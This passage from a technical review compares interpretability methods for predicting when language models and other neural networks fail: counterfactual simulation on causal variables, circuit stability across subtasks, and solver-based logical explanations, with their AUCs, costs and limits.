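On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism often made little difference. A probe on the last prompt token beat counterfactual simulation on PriceTag (0.96 against 0.91), UnlearnHP (0.94 against 0.92) and MMLU (0.80 against 0.79). Simulation had an advantage mainly when the inputs changed. On IOI, the AUC of the best confidence score fell from 0.94 to 0.77 when the prompts used Chinese names, while that of simulation stayed very close to 1.

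The size of the shift mattered too. In one of the RAVEL shifts, the prompt begins with two example cities from the same country. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model was still 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. When both came from Suriname, the model's accuracy was 72%, and confidence fell to 0.74 while simulation stayed at 0.93. (The AUCs for "one country" in the main results match those for Suriname, although the accuracy given there is 78%.)

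The advantage was also small on MMLU, whose questions range from abstract algebra to international law. The researchers' account of this task covers only how the model picks an option, not the knowledge of algebra or law needed to pick the right one. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer can still pick that answer in the usual way.

An AUC of 0.86 also does not make individual warnings reliable. Suppose a predictor flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 9% of all answers are wrong, as on PriceTag with a different currency, only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

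### Is it the causal role that helps?

Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in which activations it uses and what it does with them. Training the same kind of probe, with the same labels, on different activations isolates the effect of the activations. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last prompt token, so there is little to compare. On the other six shifts, probes on causal variables had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for those on the last token and 0.68 for those on background activations. Choosing activations by their causal role therefore helps even without simulation.

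However, a causal role isn't enough to predict success. Huang and colleagues found that some subspaces in earlier layers strongly controlled the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. The model probably computes the variables in these subspaces easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

Causal tests may not always be necessary either. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fitted more than one rule. Observational tools, which don't intervene on the model, could predict how these transformers behaved on new kinds of string. This is a toy task, but the result is evidence against the idea that only intervention can explain behaviour.

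### What the methods need to know beforehand

Counterfactual simulation requires an account of the task, a set of prompts the model answers correctly, and a way to work out the expected answer after each swap. The most accurate version also needs a rule for recognising the answer in the model's output. When the PriceTag prompts used a different currency, this rule raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.86.

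In principle, neither simulation nor value probing needs examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model is 97% accurate. But the researchers did need wrong answers to choose the layers, because they based the choice on how well the layers separated right from wrong answers on familiar validation prompts.

Simulation with $k$ familiar prompts also takes about $k$ times as much computation as answering the question once, so Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-weight model. Value probing needs no extra runs once the researcher has found the subspace.

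### Circuit stability

Researchers sometimes want to know which kinds of input a model will handle badly rather than which answers are wrong. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) suggests checking whether the model uses its components consistently. The idea is that a model with one method for adding numbers should use it however long the numbers are, while a model with a different method for each length will eventually encounter a length for which it has no method.

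Sun avoids choosing a cut-off by keeping the average attribution scores of all edges, which he calls a soft circuit, $c$. He divides a task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit for each, and measures the rank correlation $\rho$ between them. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

$$\inf_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is one way of dividing the task, and $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn at random from $S$. The average correlation must exceed $\varepsilon$ for every division under consideration.

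The main experiment tested Gemma-2-2B on addition. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. Sun linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, and five groups emerged:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

Swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, which should not happen in a model that has learned that $a + b = b + a$. Within a group, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

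A second experiment tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on expressions such as "not (True)". Parentheses never change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but adding them significantly changed the model's soft circuits, and its accuracy fell by 40%. The soft circuits also changed for expressions that included "and", where parentheses can change the value, but accuracy held up. Sun interprets the change in circuits as a sign of failure in the first case and of success in the second. A researcher can therefore use such a change to predict failure only if they already know that the correct method should stay the same.

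In the last experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step raised their accuracy and circuit stability. But Sun divided these questions at random, so the test measured how much the scores vary between samples of the same task. He acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

All of this evidence is correlational. Sun says the addition results indicate a "potential causal link", but no experiment changed a model's stability directly and then measured the effect on accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning changes much more than stability. A rank correlation over all of Gemma's 79,000 edges also depends heavily on the order of edges that hardly matter, which was a poor guide to faithfulness when Hanna and colleagues compared selection methods.

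The experiments also did not forecast performance on inputs the researcher had yet to see. Sun computed a soft circuit for every subtask, using examples with known answers. Anyone with those examples can measure the model's accuracy directly, with less computation.

### Proving the output over a whole region

Logical explanations replace a forecast with a proof. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, define a logical explanation of a class $c$ as a condition $\varphi$ that at least one input satisfies, where

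$$\text{for every possible input } x:\quad \varphi(x) \Rightarrow \text{the network assigns } x \text{ to } c$$

The set of inputs that satisfy $\varphi$ is its impact space. One of their examples is a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\;2x_1 + x_3) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\;-x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

The network outputs class 1 if $h_1 - 4h_2$ is at least as large as $-h_1 + 4h_2$, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), $h_1$ is 5 and $h_2$ is 0, so it outputs class 1.

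Now suppose that the first neuron stays active and the second stays inactive, which requires $2x_1 + x_3 > 0$ and $x_2 \le x_1 + x_3$. The network then compares a positive number with its negative, so it always chooses class 1. These two conditions are therefore a logical explanation, and they cover five sixths of all possible inputs. Some inputs in class 1 don't meet them. At (1, 2.5, 1), for example, the second neuron is slightly active, but the network still chooses class 1.

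Larger networks need a solver, a program that determines whether any input can satisfy a set of conditions. Kolárik and colleagues use one to prove that the original input can't belong to another class, then extract a looser condition from the proof with a technique called Craig interpolation. This is difficult because every hidden neuron can be active or inactive, so the number of combinations can double with each neuron.

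Guiding and fixing both reduce the solver's work. With guiding, the solver first tries the state each neuron had on the original input. Fixing holds chosen neurons in that state and adds the corresponding conditions to the explanation, which keeps the proof valid for the original network. A hybrid version fixes only the neurons that stay in the same state when a small change to the input changes the network's predicted class. A poor choice of neurons can shrink the region the explanation covers or slow the search, but the guarantee still holds.

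### How large and how general?

The researchers tested fully connected networks, mostly with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. The deepest had 14 hidden layers, or 700 hidden neurons, and classified small images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. Networks for two medical tasks had up to eight layers. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. An earlier method that encodes the network directly never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding and fixing handled much deeper networks, although some runs still timed out. More of the methods timed out on networks with 200 neurons per layer.

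To compare generality, the researchers checked whether one explanation's region contained another's. On networks with one to four layers trained on heart-attack data, fixing all the neurons gave a region at least as large as guiding did in every case. This is surprising because fixing adds restrictions, but it also simplifies the problem, which seems to make the proof easier to generalise. The regions can also follow relationships between features, such as $x_2 \le x_1 + x_3$, whereas VeriX, an earlier tool, can only produce a separate range for each feature.

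These comparisons don't measure how many real inputs fall inside a region. The fastest version of interpolation usually covered little more than the original input, and the version used for most comparisons stays close to it. The formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, which is too much for a person to read, although other software can draw pictures of the regions.

The proof guarantees that the network makes the same choice throughout the region, even if it misclassifies the original image. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network.

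### What each approach offers

| | Counterfactual simulation | Circuit stability | Logical explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Whether an answer is right | Whether performance varies between kinds of input | The class of every input in a region |
| Guarantee | None | None | A proof, assuming exact arithmetic |
| Needs | An account of the task and correctly answered prompts | Examples of each kind of input, with answers | All the weights and one input |
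| Cost | Many extra runs per answer | Several runs per example | Up to minutes of solving per input |
| Size of networks tested | Up to 13 billion weights | Up to 9 billion weights | Up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons, and some networks with 200 neurons per layer |

None of these approaches predicts everything a user might want to know about a model's future behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes predictions about a model's current answer from predictions about what it would do if someone reran it or changed the prompt. Users can test what it would do by rerunning it, but for models that reason at length, this can take dozens to hundreds of runs per prompt.

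### Would a black-box predictor do as well?

A black-box predictor uses only the prompt and the model's output. The closest that Huang and colleagues come to testing one is with confidence scores, which make almost no use of the labelled examples. A classifier trained on the text of the same prompts and answers, with the same labels, would be a fairer comparison. The paper does not include one, so it shows that causal variables outperform other activations and confidence scores, but not that they outperform every black-box predictor.

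Such a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the dataset, because the researchers computed each AUC within a single shift. But it might do well on PriceTag, because a price of 12.01 is probably harder to compare with a limit of 12 than a price of 3 is, and the size of the gap is visible in the text whatever the currency. Prompts with Chinese names offer less obvious clues about which ones the model gets wrong, and simulation beat confidence by one of its largest margins on that shift.

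Sun's analysis suggests a strong black-box alternative to circuit stability. Within two of the groups of addition problems, he fitted curves that predict accuracy from the number of digits alone, and they explained over 99% of the variation. The close fit is not very surprising, because each curve has three adjustable parameters and only about eight data points. But the groups are also defined by the lengths of the numbers, so a researcher could make the same predictions without looking inside the model.

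In image models, *Inside-Out* proposes using circuits to choose between models and to monitor them after release when no labels are available, on the grounds that confidence and other output-based measures are often unreliable. Here again, the comparison is with output-based measures, not with a predictor trained on the inputs.

A black-box test can support only a weaker claim than a proof, but it takes much less computation. If a classifier gives the same class on 1,000 random inputs from a region, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that it gives another class on less than 0.3% of that region. That may be enough for ordinary inputs, but not when someone is deliberately searching for the exceptions.
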